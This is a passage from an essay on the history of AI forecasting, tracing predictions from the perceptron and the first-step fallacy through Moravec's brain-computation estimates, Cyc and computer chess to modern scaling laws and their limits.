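Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted a machine that learned in something like the way a brain does. His perceptron took a picture as a pattern of lit and unlit points. Detectors, each wired to some of the points, sent signals to an output unit, which multiplied each signal by a weight, added the results and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. The machine learned by changing the weights after mistakes. It added the detectors' signals to the weights if the unit had failed to fire when it should have, and subtracted them if the unit had fired when it shouldn't have. Rosenblatt and others proved that if some set of weights gives the right answers, this rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

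In July 1958, Rosenblatt and the US Navy, which funded him, showed the press an IBM 704 simulating a small perceptron. After about fifty trials, it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *New Navy Device Learns by Doing*, published in the New York Times on 8 July, reported that the Navy expected the device eventually to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The article also predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and translate speech instantly.

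Good was also interested in perceptrons, and lectured on them at IBM in June 1959 (Good 1959, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*). In a report from the same year, which Muehlhauser quotes, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, if it came within a century at all. That range runs from about 1972 to 1989. Samuel, who worked at IBM, was much less impressed. In a footnote citing Rosenblatt, he mentioned someone else's comparison of a digital computer to a flatworm's nervous system, and said that extending it to these random networks would be unfair to the worm.

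A very small example shows the limits of a simple perceptron. A unit has two inputs, each 1 or 0, a threshold of 0.5, and two weights that start at zero. It must learn "exclusive or" (XOR), which means firing when exactly one input is on. The learning rule then runs as follows.

| Inputs | Correct response | Weighted total | Actual response | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | fire | 0 | silent | 1, 0 |
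| 0, 1 | fire | 0 | silent | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | silent | 2 | fires | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0 | silent | 0 | silent | 0, 0 |

After four inputs the weights are back where they started, so the cycle repeats forever. No choice of weights and threshold solves the problem. For the unit to stay off when both inputs are off, the threshold *t* can't be negative. For it to fire for either input alone, each weight must exceed *t*. The two weights together then exceed 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

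A perceptron can solve XOR if it has a detector connected to both inputs. The detector sends a signal only when both are on, and that signal has a weight of −2, so the total is 1 when one input is on and 0 otherwise. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed why this remedy doesn't extend to larger problems. XOR is the smallest case of deciding whether an odd number of points is lit. They proved that on a grid of any size, a perceptron can make this decision only if at least one of its detectors connects to every point, so a grid of 400 points needs a detector with 400 connections. A small perceptron's success was therefore weak evidence for forecasters of what a larger one could do.

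Textbooks say that this book helped end most funding for neural networks. But Minsky and Papert also wrongly guessed that adding more layers would probably not help. In the 1980s researchers found a practical way to train the layers between input and output, and today's language models are multilayer networks. Computers now recognise faces and translate speech. So the perceptron was an early step toward machines that can do much of what the Navy promised, but getting there took about sixty years and several inventions whose timing nobody in 1958 could have predicted.

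### The first-step fallacy

In 1954 a computer at IBM translated about sixty Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and one of the project's leaders thought the problem might be largely solved in three to five years. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation in the 1950s and gave this kind of mistake its name, objected that people assume the step from being unable to do something to doing it badly covers most of the distance, when the step from doing it badly to doing it well is usually much larger. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found that machines had not translated general scientific text and had no immediate prospect of doing so.

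The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus found the same pattern across the whole field. His RAND report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), described early successes in games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, each followed by unexpected difficulty. He wrote that getting mercury out of what looked like dirt had encouraged alchemists to keep trying to make gold for centuries. He thought that people ignore irrelevant possibilities without examining them, whereas a program had to go through them one at a time, which would become hopeless as problems grew. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he argued that calling something a first step assumes that there is a last one, and that climbing higher on a hill every day is no reason to expect to reach the sky.

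By 1982 the idea was familiar enough for Fortune magazine to use it. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, the magazine described the fallacy as treating a simple program that works as a first step toward a useful thinking machine. It said that researchers who tried to go further had usually run into the combinatorial explosion.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) revived it for modern systems in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*. The first of the four fallacies she identified is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She pointed out that people had described IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its quiz-playing system Watson and OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 as first steps. She argued that the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense, the large stock of everyday knowledge that people use without noticing.

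The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar case about current models, though he doesn't use the name. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) contrasts two statements by the head of Google DeepMind. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including Einstein's ability to come up with a new theory, and that current systems were nowhere near this, no matter how many of Paul Erdős's open math problems they solved. He put AGI five to ten years away. A few months later, at Stanford, he said 2030, plus or minus a year. Marcus agreed with the January statement and predicted that AGI would not arrive this decade.

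This is in substance the first-step argument, since it denies that solving more set problems leads to inventing a theory. But part of the disagreement is about how to define AGI. A system could do most cognitive work as well as people do without matching Einstein, since most people don't match him either. The January timeline that Marcus endorsed runs from 2031 to 2036, well before the median expert forecast of 2050 from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

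It is a fallacy to assume that a first success guarantees the rest, but that doesn't mean the rest will fail. Anyone who had predicted failure after every early success would eventually have been wrong about chess, checkers and translation. Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that no program could work out the meaning of "the box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for his toy box, because it would have to know the relative sizes of boxes, writing pens and playpens. Language models now handle such sentences easily. Dreyfus, another sceptic, lost to the chess program Mac Hack in 1967.

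Forecasters with a measured trend can also reply that the name "first-step fallacy" no longer fits, because there have been many steps and people have measured them. This answers Bar-Hillel's complaint that the later steps get harder, since the trend would show it if they did. It doesn't answer Dreyfus's objection, because his climber could record his altitude accurately every day and still be wrong about where the hill leads. The climber's mistake corresponds to what this report calls the threshold assumption.

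### How many people believed the early forecasts

Muehlhauser objects to the comparison on different grounds, arguing that people now exaggerate how wild the early forecasts were. His best-known example is Simon's statement in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, a popular history, repeats it as a promise about 1985. In context, Simon was discussing how people and machines would divide work. He expected people to keep an advantage in handling rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service.

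Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant anything like HLMI. That seems right about cost, because HLMI has to be cheaper than people at every task. But Simon distinguished what machines could technologically do from what it would pay to have them do, and his famous words are about the technology. Comparative advantage can leave people with jobs even if machines can do all of them. The full passage makes a cautious forecast about employment and a very bold one about ability, and the forecast about ability was still wrong.

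The case of Minsky is clearer. Nobody disputes that he wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. He vehemently denied saying it and later called the quotation made up. The article's author, Brad Darrach, is a poor witness. He misspelled the name of Shakey, the Stanford robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could travel about the moon for months when it could barely manage a straight corridor. By 1982, according to American Heritage, Minsky was calling artificial intelligence one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

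The 1972 survey also seems to support Muehlhauser, since 42% of the computer scientists surveyed expected human-level systems to take more than fifty years. But the median respondent was among the 32% who said twenty to fifty years, which puts the median forecast between 1992 and 2022. Even this fairly sober forecast was too early by the definition of AGI used here. The survey also came after the setbacks in translation and neural networks, so it doesn't show what the same people would have predicted in 1958, and it didn't measure their confidence.

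A panel discussion from 1961 provides better evidence of contemporary doubt. Minsky said that the IBM 704 was now solving problems an order of magnitude more difficult than two or three years earlier. This was the closest any of the optimists came to describing a trend in ability, but he gave no measure of difficulty. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait for the things Minsky was betting on, and whether he would live that long. He ended with a joke about the head of NASA, who had announced on television a step-by-step programme "in which each step is based on the next".

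Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was on the same panel and mostly agreed with Pierce. He thought pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple job and large groups of components did the work together. This is a reasonable description of a modern neural network, and he gave it while most of the field was writing rules. He said that designing such a computer might take very penetrating insights. In 1963 he added that simulated nerve nets had at most a few thousand cells while the brain had some ten billion, and that even with ten billion nobody would know how to connect them. He expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programs within ten or twenty years, but thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

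These doubts came from people looking at the same programs as Simon and Minsky. Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of study, particularly if he had talked mostly to them. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He expected to dislike Dreyfus's 1965 report but found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, though he says he can't know how it would have struck him without fifty years of hindsight.

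The early evidence was fresh and impressive, but not everyone who knew it well was convinced. The same is true of today's evidence, so having informed doubters doesn't distinguish the two periods. Always siding with the doubters doesn't help much either. It would have been right in 1961 but wrong over the 18 months that Todd scored, when the more cautious groups underestimated progress the most.

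### What a forecaster could have tested in 1958

A forecaster in 1958 could have seen, without waiting until 1967, that the results would not extend as quickly as Simon and Newell expected. The simplest check was to plot effort against difficulty. The Logic Theorist's running times, published nine months before the Pittsburgh talk, already rose steeply with the length of the proof. Anyone who extended that curve to proofs of twenty or thirty steps would have seen that the program needed either an impossible amount of computing or much better heuristics. Forecasters can run the same check today by recording how much computing a model uses to complete tasks of one hour, four hours and sixteen hours. If the computing grows in proportion to task length, that would be encouraging, but if it multiplies with each extra hour, today's models would be following the same pattern as the Logic Theorist.

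Earlier forecasters could also have tested whether a program could take on a task from another field without being rewritten. The Logic Theorist could not have played checkers, and Samuel had said that his method needed reprogramming for each application. Newell himself wrote about the limits of the field's methods in "Limitations of the Current Stock of Ideas about Problem Solving", a chapter in *Electronic Information Handling* (1965). Today's models pass this test, at least for tasks that resemble their training data, which is the best reason to think the comparison with 1958 is unfair.

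Samuel's program should have played strong opponents sooner. One game against Nealey gave the program a reputation that eight losses to real masters couldn't undo, and the description of Nealey came from IBM, which had an interest in the result. The modern equivalent is for outsiders to choose the test and keep the questions secret. Some organisations already do this, though a company can still train its models on problems that resemble the published ones.

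The most informative test in 1958 would have been to remove the conditions that made the early problems easy, above all the exact goal. Simon and Newell had themselves given the example of drafting a sick-leave policy. No program of the time could have begun to write one, and a forecaster who asked for one would have learned more than from seeing ten more theorems proved. A current model can write one in seconds, which is a very large change, but the quality of the draft is harder to judge. A personnel manager can quickly grade it for clarity and obvious mistakes. Finding out whether it leads people to come to work with the flu, or to stay home when they are well, will take a couple of winters.

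## Measured trends used by forecasters before deep learning

Some forecasters used measured trends to predict when human-level AI would arrive long before deep learning. In the collection of past forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, only three were made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men estimated the computing power of the human brain and extended the trend in computer hardware until it reached that figure. The collection lacks several forecasts that Muehlhauser came across, but it suggests that people who published a date in those years usually had a measured trend to support it. The hardware trend had little to do with the excitement of the early 1980s about expert systems, programs that use hand-written rules to imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field.

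### Good's dates and prices

I. J. Good's forecasts included numbers that were not based on a trend. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about twenty years, and supposed that a machine costing perhaps $100 million would be good enough to design a better one. In 1962 he guessed 1978, at about five times the cost. In 1965 he said only that an "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as one that far surpasses everything the cleverest person can do intellectually, would more probably than not exist before the end of the century. The paragraph containing that definition is the only part of the paper that jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, had ever seen anyone cite.

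Between 1959 and 1970, Good's central date moved back fifteen years, from 1979 to 1994. He was apparently learning that the problem was harder than he had thought, but he had nothing he could measure to find out how much harder. The ranges he put around his dates and prices express only how unsure he felt, although they look like error bars. Nothing he could have recorded in 1965 would have shown whether 1978 was still on course, because the price of a machine as clever as a baby depended on the price of one as clever as a lizard, and nobody had built either. *Musing On AI From 1964* (Williams, 2026) points out that Good also thought a breakthrough would require a better understanding of the brain, and a cost estimate can't predict when that will come.

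### Moravec's calculation

Moravec came to the subject through his work on robots that navigated by camera. They stopped for up to 15 minutes after every metre to process their images, and he concluded that AI researchers were using computers that were far too slow. His adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas.

*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) contains an early version of the calculation. Moravec assumed that the optic nerve has a million fibres, and that the visual cortex is a thousand times as deep as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as finding edges. The eye handles about ten images a second, so on these figures the visual system performs some 10,000 operations a second, each on a million-point image. The PDP-10, then the standard computer in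 AI laboratories, needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this gap by a factor of about ten, because a program might not need to apply every operation to the whole picture. He thought electronics could close a millionfold gap in ten years.

His best-known forecast is in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. It has four steps.

1. **The retina.** Moravec chose the retina because scientists understood it better than any other large circuit in the nervous system. He later spelled out the arithmetic in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* The retina seems to process about ten million-point images a second, and a robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Ten million points a second times 100 instructions gives a billion instructions a second. In *The Universal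 Robot*, he compared this to the Cray 2, then one of the world's fastest supercomputers.
2. **The brain.** He multiplied the retina's figure by 10,000, which gave ten trillion operations a second for the whole brain.
3. **The hardware trend.** He plotted how much calculation a dollar had bought at different times, starting with people doing sums by hand. The chart in his next book, Moravec (1998), *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, covers 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. From 1940 to 1980, the power that a given sum could buy rose a millionfold, or a thousandfold every twenty years.
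4. **The date.** In the mid-1980s, a computer that did a million operations a second cost tens of thousands of dollars. The brain needed ten million times more. At a thousandfold every twenty years, that takes about 47 years and leads to the early 2030s. Moravec's own answer was slightly earlier, about 2020 or 2030 for a $10,000 computer, presumably because he drew the curve a little steeper. The book also promised "human equivalence in 40 years", hence the year 2028 that people now attach to it.

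The second step is the loosest. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, says that he extrapolated from the retina by counting neurons. But his figures elsewhere are 100 million neurons for the retina and about a hundred billion for a humanlike nervous system, a factor of 1,000, which would make the brain ten times less demanding than he had estimated. In the 1990s he switched to comparing volumes, since brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and this raised his estimate tenfold to 100 trillion. He had no experiment that could show which method was right.

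His forecasts changed accordingly.

| When he made it | Brain's operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | a million linked microprocessors, costing a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | a supercomputer, given the effort that weapons laboratories put into theirs | about 2000 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
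| 1998 | 100 trillion | a $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

Moravec's date slipped by more than forty years mainly because he changed two guesses, one about how much anyone would pay for the computer and the other about how much computing the brain does. The trend had very little to do with it. Lowering the price from a few billion dollars to $10,000 means waiting for computing to become several hundred thousand times cheaper, which takes about 36 years at a thousandfold every twenty years. Raising the estimate of the brain's computing tenfold adds another seven. Together these changes move the date from 1984 to about 2027, almost exactly where Moravec put it in 1988.

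### How the forecast compares with later computers

The hardware half of Moravec's 1988 forecast was largely accurate. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach ten trillion operations a second before 2010. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their combined speed at over ten trillion. He also expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach the same speed by 2030. In 2017, Nvidia released a $699 graphics card with a peak speed of about 11 trillion, although the card needs a computer to run in and few programs keep it at its peak. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a 2026 list of interview questions, calls this half of the forecast "remarkably accurate".

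But these machines did not give their owners anything like human-level AI. Moravec didn't think the Virginia Tech machine would become intelligent by itself. He noted in 2004 that such supercomputers were not available for robotics, and that the vehicles his company was building ran at about a billion operations a second, which by his estimate roughly matched the brain of a guppy. His dates for intelligence also changed independently of his dates for hardware. *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995) gives Moravec's forecast for human-level robots as 2040. A few years later, in *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected robot brains to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after he thought the hardware would be cheap.

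New York magazine found Moravec in 2026 and asked whether his 1988 prediction still held. He said things were more or less on track and that it wouldn't take that long, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026). The magazine's writer called his method crude but thought the prediction had ended up on target. That judgment seems premature, since 2028 has not arrived and forecasters' estimates for AGI still differ by decades.

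Even if AGI does arrive in 2028, Moravec's route to the date was partly wrong. He expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people designed by hand for particular abilities. Geoffrey Hinton was working on neural networks a few metres from his office at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, and Moravec thought that this research was a dead end. He also priced the computing needed to *run* a mind, whereas today's companies spend enormous amounts of computing on *training* one. GPT-4's training took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's estimate. A computer that matched Moravec's 1988 brain would have needed more than 60,000 years to do it. (Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors, a forecast from 2020, also starts from estimates of the brain but tries to price the training.)

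Still, while most of his colleagues thought the bottleneck was ideas, he was right on the important point that researchers would find the ideas once they had enough computing power to try things out. He compared this to early aircraft. Designing a wing from first principles is slow, but with enough power almost anything will fly, and engineers can then improve it.

Moravec argued that AI performance keeps pace with the hardware researchers can get, and he had some evidence for this. AI researchers' computers stayed at about a million operations a second for some 35 years, until around 1990. By the mid-1990s, researchers had workstations a hundred times faster, and robots began to drive long distances at speed, which had been impossible before. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, found the hypothesis provocative enough that he considered becoming much more hopeful about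 AI, but he complained that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections.

Progress in automated driving gave little reason to think that a machine with enough computing power would also learn to run a business or write a good sick-leave policy. It was a single episode, in which cameras and algorithms improved along with the computers. Driving also depends heavily on vision, the ability Moravec had used to make his estimate.

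Other experts also disagreed about how much computing power a machine would need to match a person. In 1961 Marvin Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. The 704 executed about 40,000 instructions a second. Moravec's 1988 figure was more than a hundred million times higher, a gap that would take over fifty years to close on his own hardware trend. A forecaster who knew the trend perfectly, but was unsure whether Minsky or Moravec was right about the brain, could have defended almost any date from 1961 to the 2030s.

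### Cyc

Douglas Lenat estimated the work needed for general competence by counting rules of everyday knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's plan to build intelligent computers. He thought that programs failed outside their narrow fields because they lacked common sense, so his team wrote down everyday knowledge in a logical notation, for example that a person can't be in two places at once. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years, or about three rules per person per working day. He expected that after roughly a decade of entering facts by hand, Cyc would know enough to learn mainly by reading.

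Every week, Lenat's staff could count the facts they had entered and see how close they were to their target. By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc held tens of millions of entries, and the project had used something like 2,000 person-years. Not all of those entries were rules in the 1986 sense, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but Cyc had passed the original target many times over without becoming generally competent or learning mainly by reading. The target was a guess about how many facts common sense contains, and it assumed, perhaps wrongly, that common sense consists of facts.

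### Computer chess

Unlike Moravec and Lenat, chess programmers measured how much ability they gained from each increase in computing. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, and programmers measure the depth of its search in plies, or moves by one player. Even with methods that skip hopeless lines, each extra ply requires about five times as much computing. Chess also has a rating scale based on game results. If a player scores a fraction *s* of the points against an opponent, the player's rating minus the opponent's is 400 × log₁₀(*s*/(1 − *s*)). A player who scores half the points is level with the opponent, and one who scores 20% is about 240 points weaker.

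In 1977 Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built Belle, a computer that could only play chess. By 1980 it was examining 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, and it cost about $17,000. According to *a short history of computer chess*, general-purpose supercomputers examined about 5,000 positions a second and looked seven plies ahead, while Belle looked eight or nine. This roughly matches the fivefold rule, by which just over thirty times the speed should add a little over two plies.

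Thompson then measured how much each extra ply improved Belle's play. In the late 1970s he had versions that searched to different depths play each other in twenty-game matches. The three-ply version scored 4 points against the four-ply version, and the four-ply version scored 5½ against the five-ply one. By the formula above, the fourth ply added about 240 rating points and the fifth about 170. Twenty games are too few to show that the gain was shrinking, so Thompson ran a larger experiment, in which every version from four plies to nine played twenty games against every other, 300 games in all.

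The computer scientist Monty Newborn had suggested that doubling a program's speed adds 100 rating points. If each extra ply of search multiplies the work by 5.5, searching one ply deeper takes nearly two and a half doublings and should add about 250 points. Thompson found that this held fairly well up to a rating of about 2000, roughly the level of a strong club player, after which the gains began to shrink. Another plot of ratings against search depth stayed almost straight up to about 2500. Everyone agreed that the curve had to flatten eventually, since no program can do better than perfect play, but nobody knew where. Thompson later explained that they were still on the steep part of the curve, where they couldn't tell.

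Thompson also made a forecast from the curve. He recalled in 2005 that his "fake-y" calculations in the early 1980s had put a program searching 12 or 13 plies at about world-championship level. At 5.5 times the computing per extra ply, going from Belle's eight plies to 12 or 13 requires searching between 150 million and 800 million positions a second. If speeds doubled every 18 months, as they did for a given price in the 1980s, computers would have reached that range between about 1995 and 1998. IBM's Deep Blue, which searched about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

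This is a very good result, but I combined the evidence knowing the answer, and Thompson described his calculation eight years after Deep Blue's victory. A forecaster in 1982 would have had to choose between the straight curve and the flattening one. Belle was also playing copies of itself, which shared its blind spots, so the gaps could have been different against people. The trend was reliable for a given program, but programmers kept changing their programs, and the curve changed from one program to another. Hans Berliner, who built a rival chess machine called HiTech, showed this by comparing it with LoTech, a version from which he had removed most of the chess knowledge. The two gained strength from extra speed at very different rates.

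Even so, it was a much better basis for predicting a date than anyone had had before. Simon's prediction that a computer would be champion by 1967 was thirty years too early. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet McCarthy and Allen Newell $1,000 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and *Chess and Informatics* (the source of these dates) records that he won the match in 1978 by 4½ points to 1½. A computer first reached a master's rating in 1981. Someone who knew Thompson's results could have followed this progress and predicted the rest fairly well.

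None of this helped forecasters predict when general intelligence would arrive. Muehlhauser quotes Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recalled that the first AI researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would take them to the core of human intellectual behaviour. If they had been right, Thompson's curve would also have tracked progress toward AGI, which would have arrived in about 1997. But the extra speed of Belle and Deep Blue was in circuits that generated chess moves and judged chess positions, so doubling it improved only their chess.

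Thompson could test the link between computing power and ability because chess already had ratings and he could quickly play two versions of a program against each other. Moravec had a longer and better record of computing power than Thompson did, but there was no rating for general ability. He could not measure how much closer ten times the power brought a computer to a person, so he could not test the most important step in his forecast until the machine it predicted existed.

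## What scaling laws predict and what they leave out

Scaling laws partly supply the measured link between computing power and performance that Moravec lacked. They show how much a language model improves at its training task with more parameters, text and compute, and they hold over a far wider range than Ken Thompson's chess experiments covered. But they describe prediction error, and nobody knows how to convert that into a measure of general ability.

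### How the laws work

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and its **loss** is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If a text continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 1% has a loss of 4.6. Researchers average the loss over a large sample of text that they did not train the model on.

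Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to 1.5 billion. When the team plotted loss against compute with both axes logarithmic, the points fell close to a straight line, which means that they follow a power law:

*L* = (*K* / *C*)^0.050

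Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, used as efficiently as possible, and *K* is a constant that depends on details such as how researchers split the text into tokens. The exponent, 0.050, is the slope of the line. Similar formulas relate the loss to the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and to the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095.

By this formula, each tenfold increase in compute divides the loss by 10^0.050, or about 1.12, a fall of 11%. A model reaches a loss of 3 with about 8 × 10^18 operations and a loss of 2.67 with ten times as many. The geometric mean of the probability it gives the right token rises from about 5% to about 7%.

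Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a different formula to more than 400 models:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations.
- *E* is a floor. Even a perfect predictor can't know which word a writer will choose next, so some loss always remains.
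- *A* and α set how much loss comes from the model being too small. *B* and β set how much comes from too little text.

The constants Hoffmann's team published (*E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, α = 0.34, *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.28) were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of dots in a published chart and found that the constants didn't fit them. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early. Rounding had made the error worse. The corrected values are *E* = 1.817, *A* = 482, α = 0.348, *B* = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

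Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. Ten times the compute allows 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens, which lowers the loss by only 3%, to about 1.92, because most of the loss is the floor of 1.817. The part above the floor shrinks by about a third, from 0.157 to 0.104.

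### How this differs from the early demonstrations

Simon and Newell's claim about the pace of progress contained no numbers. Thompson's chess curve was numerical and covered about a 5,000-fold range of computing power. Kaplan's formula for compute covers a hundred-million-fold range. It also lets researchers predict the result of a large training run from smaller ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

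Chinchilla was a test of this kind. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind estimated the best use of the computation that had trained the company's earlier model, Gopher. One of their three methods extrapolated from runs of up to 3 × 10^21 operations to Gopher's total, which was about 190 times larger. They concluded that Gopher should have had a quarter as many parameters and four times as much text. They trained Chinchilla that way, and it predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 collections they tried. Part of the gain may have come from the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, because the team had also switched to a better one.

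That result also showed that Kaplan's team had been wrong to recommend, based on the first scaling law, putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Companies had followed the recommendation, training models of 175 to 530 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens each. The team had used the same training schedule for every model, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be, and most of its models were very small. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best balance between model size and amount of training text shifts somewhat as models grow, so fits to small models and to large ones give different predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a scaling law as a local empirical model and not a universal theorem.

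Still, researchers found the mistake within two years by running more experiments, which Moravec could never do with his estimate of the brain.

### Loss and ability

A small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. Chinchilla had about 3.5% lower loss than Gopher on ordinary web pages, but it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which was over seven points higher than Gopher. One reason is that loss is an average over all tokens, and only a few of them are hard. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a difficult problem, and a better model raises its probability from 1% to 99%. The average loss falls by less than 0.005, which would be hard to see on a graph.

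In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, which are absent in small models, present in larger ones and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the small ones. One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, where the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost nothing right and accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. If such jumps are real, forecasters can't predict them from a smooth loss curve, and AGI could arrive much earlier or much later than they would expect from the curve.

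Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Over 92% of the emergent abilities they found in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. If a model doing addition gets each digit of a four-digit answer right 50% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 6% of the time. At 70% per digit it gets 24%, and at 90% it gets 66%. Accuracy per digit improves steadily, while the score for complete answers seems to jump. When the three researchers gave partial credit, the improvement was smooth.

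They are probably right about most of these cases, but forecasters still have the same difficulty. People usually want the whole answer, and a job is a long series of steps. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, finishes a 100-step job about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. To predict this improvement, a forecaster would need to know how many steps the job has and how reliability per step depends on loss, and the scaling laws don't provide either.

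Models can even get worse at some tasks as their loss improves. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses "inverse scaling", in which larger models do worse on particular tasks. For example, when asked to give a famous phrase a different ending, larger models were more likely to give the usual one. Such tasks are exceptions, and lower loss has generally come with better performance on many kinds of test. Forecasters interested in a particular ability do better to measure it directly, as METR does with time horizons.

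### The cost of each further gain

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks people misread the straight lines. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he pointed out that the compute axis of Kaplan's graph covers many orders of magnitude and the loss axis only about half of one. By Kaplan's formula, halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times the compute. Ord called this "poor but predictable scaling". Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given loss, but it doesn't change the exponent. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he said that the industry had already halved the error once with this much more compute, and that after another halving or two "probably it's game over".

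The million depends on Kaplan's formula, which has no floor. With the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, the answer is very different.

| Quantity | Effect of ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, by Kaplan's formula | falls 11% | about 1,000,000 times |
| Chinchilla's loss, by the corrected formula | falls 3% | impossible, because the floor is in the way |
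| The part of Chinchilla's loss above the floor | falls 34% | about 50 times |

If the floor is real, the last row is the fairest measure of progress at prediction, and the returns look much less dismal. But the floor comes from a fit, and nobody has measured it directly. The original and corrected estimates differ by 0.12, almost as much as all of Chinchilla's remaining removable loss. Neither the million nor the fifty measures how much compute a useful ability requires.

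Ord himself gave reasons why companies found the laws exciting anyway. In 2020 even the largest training runs cost far less than a big company could afford. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By Kaplan's formula, each step lowers the loss by only 19%, but users noticed a very large difference each time. A model's revenue may also rise much faster than its loss falls. These are good reasons to invest, but they make the forecast depend on how long companies can keep multiplying their spending.

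### Running out of text

In Hoffmann's formula, about half of the loss above the floor for a model of Chinchilla's size comes from having too little text. If the supply stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, adding parameters will not reduce that half.

The amount of training text a model needs grows roughly as the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute requires ten times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens, about 200 times what Chinchilla used. Even Chinchilla trained on the same Wikipedia articles more than three times. The team's evidence covers only training that uses each text about once, so the formula is less reliable when companies have to reuse text.

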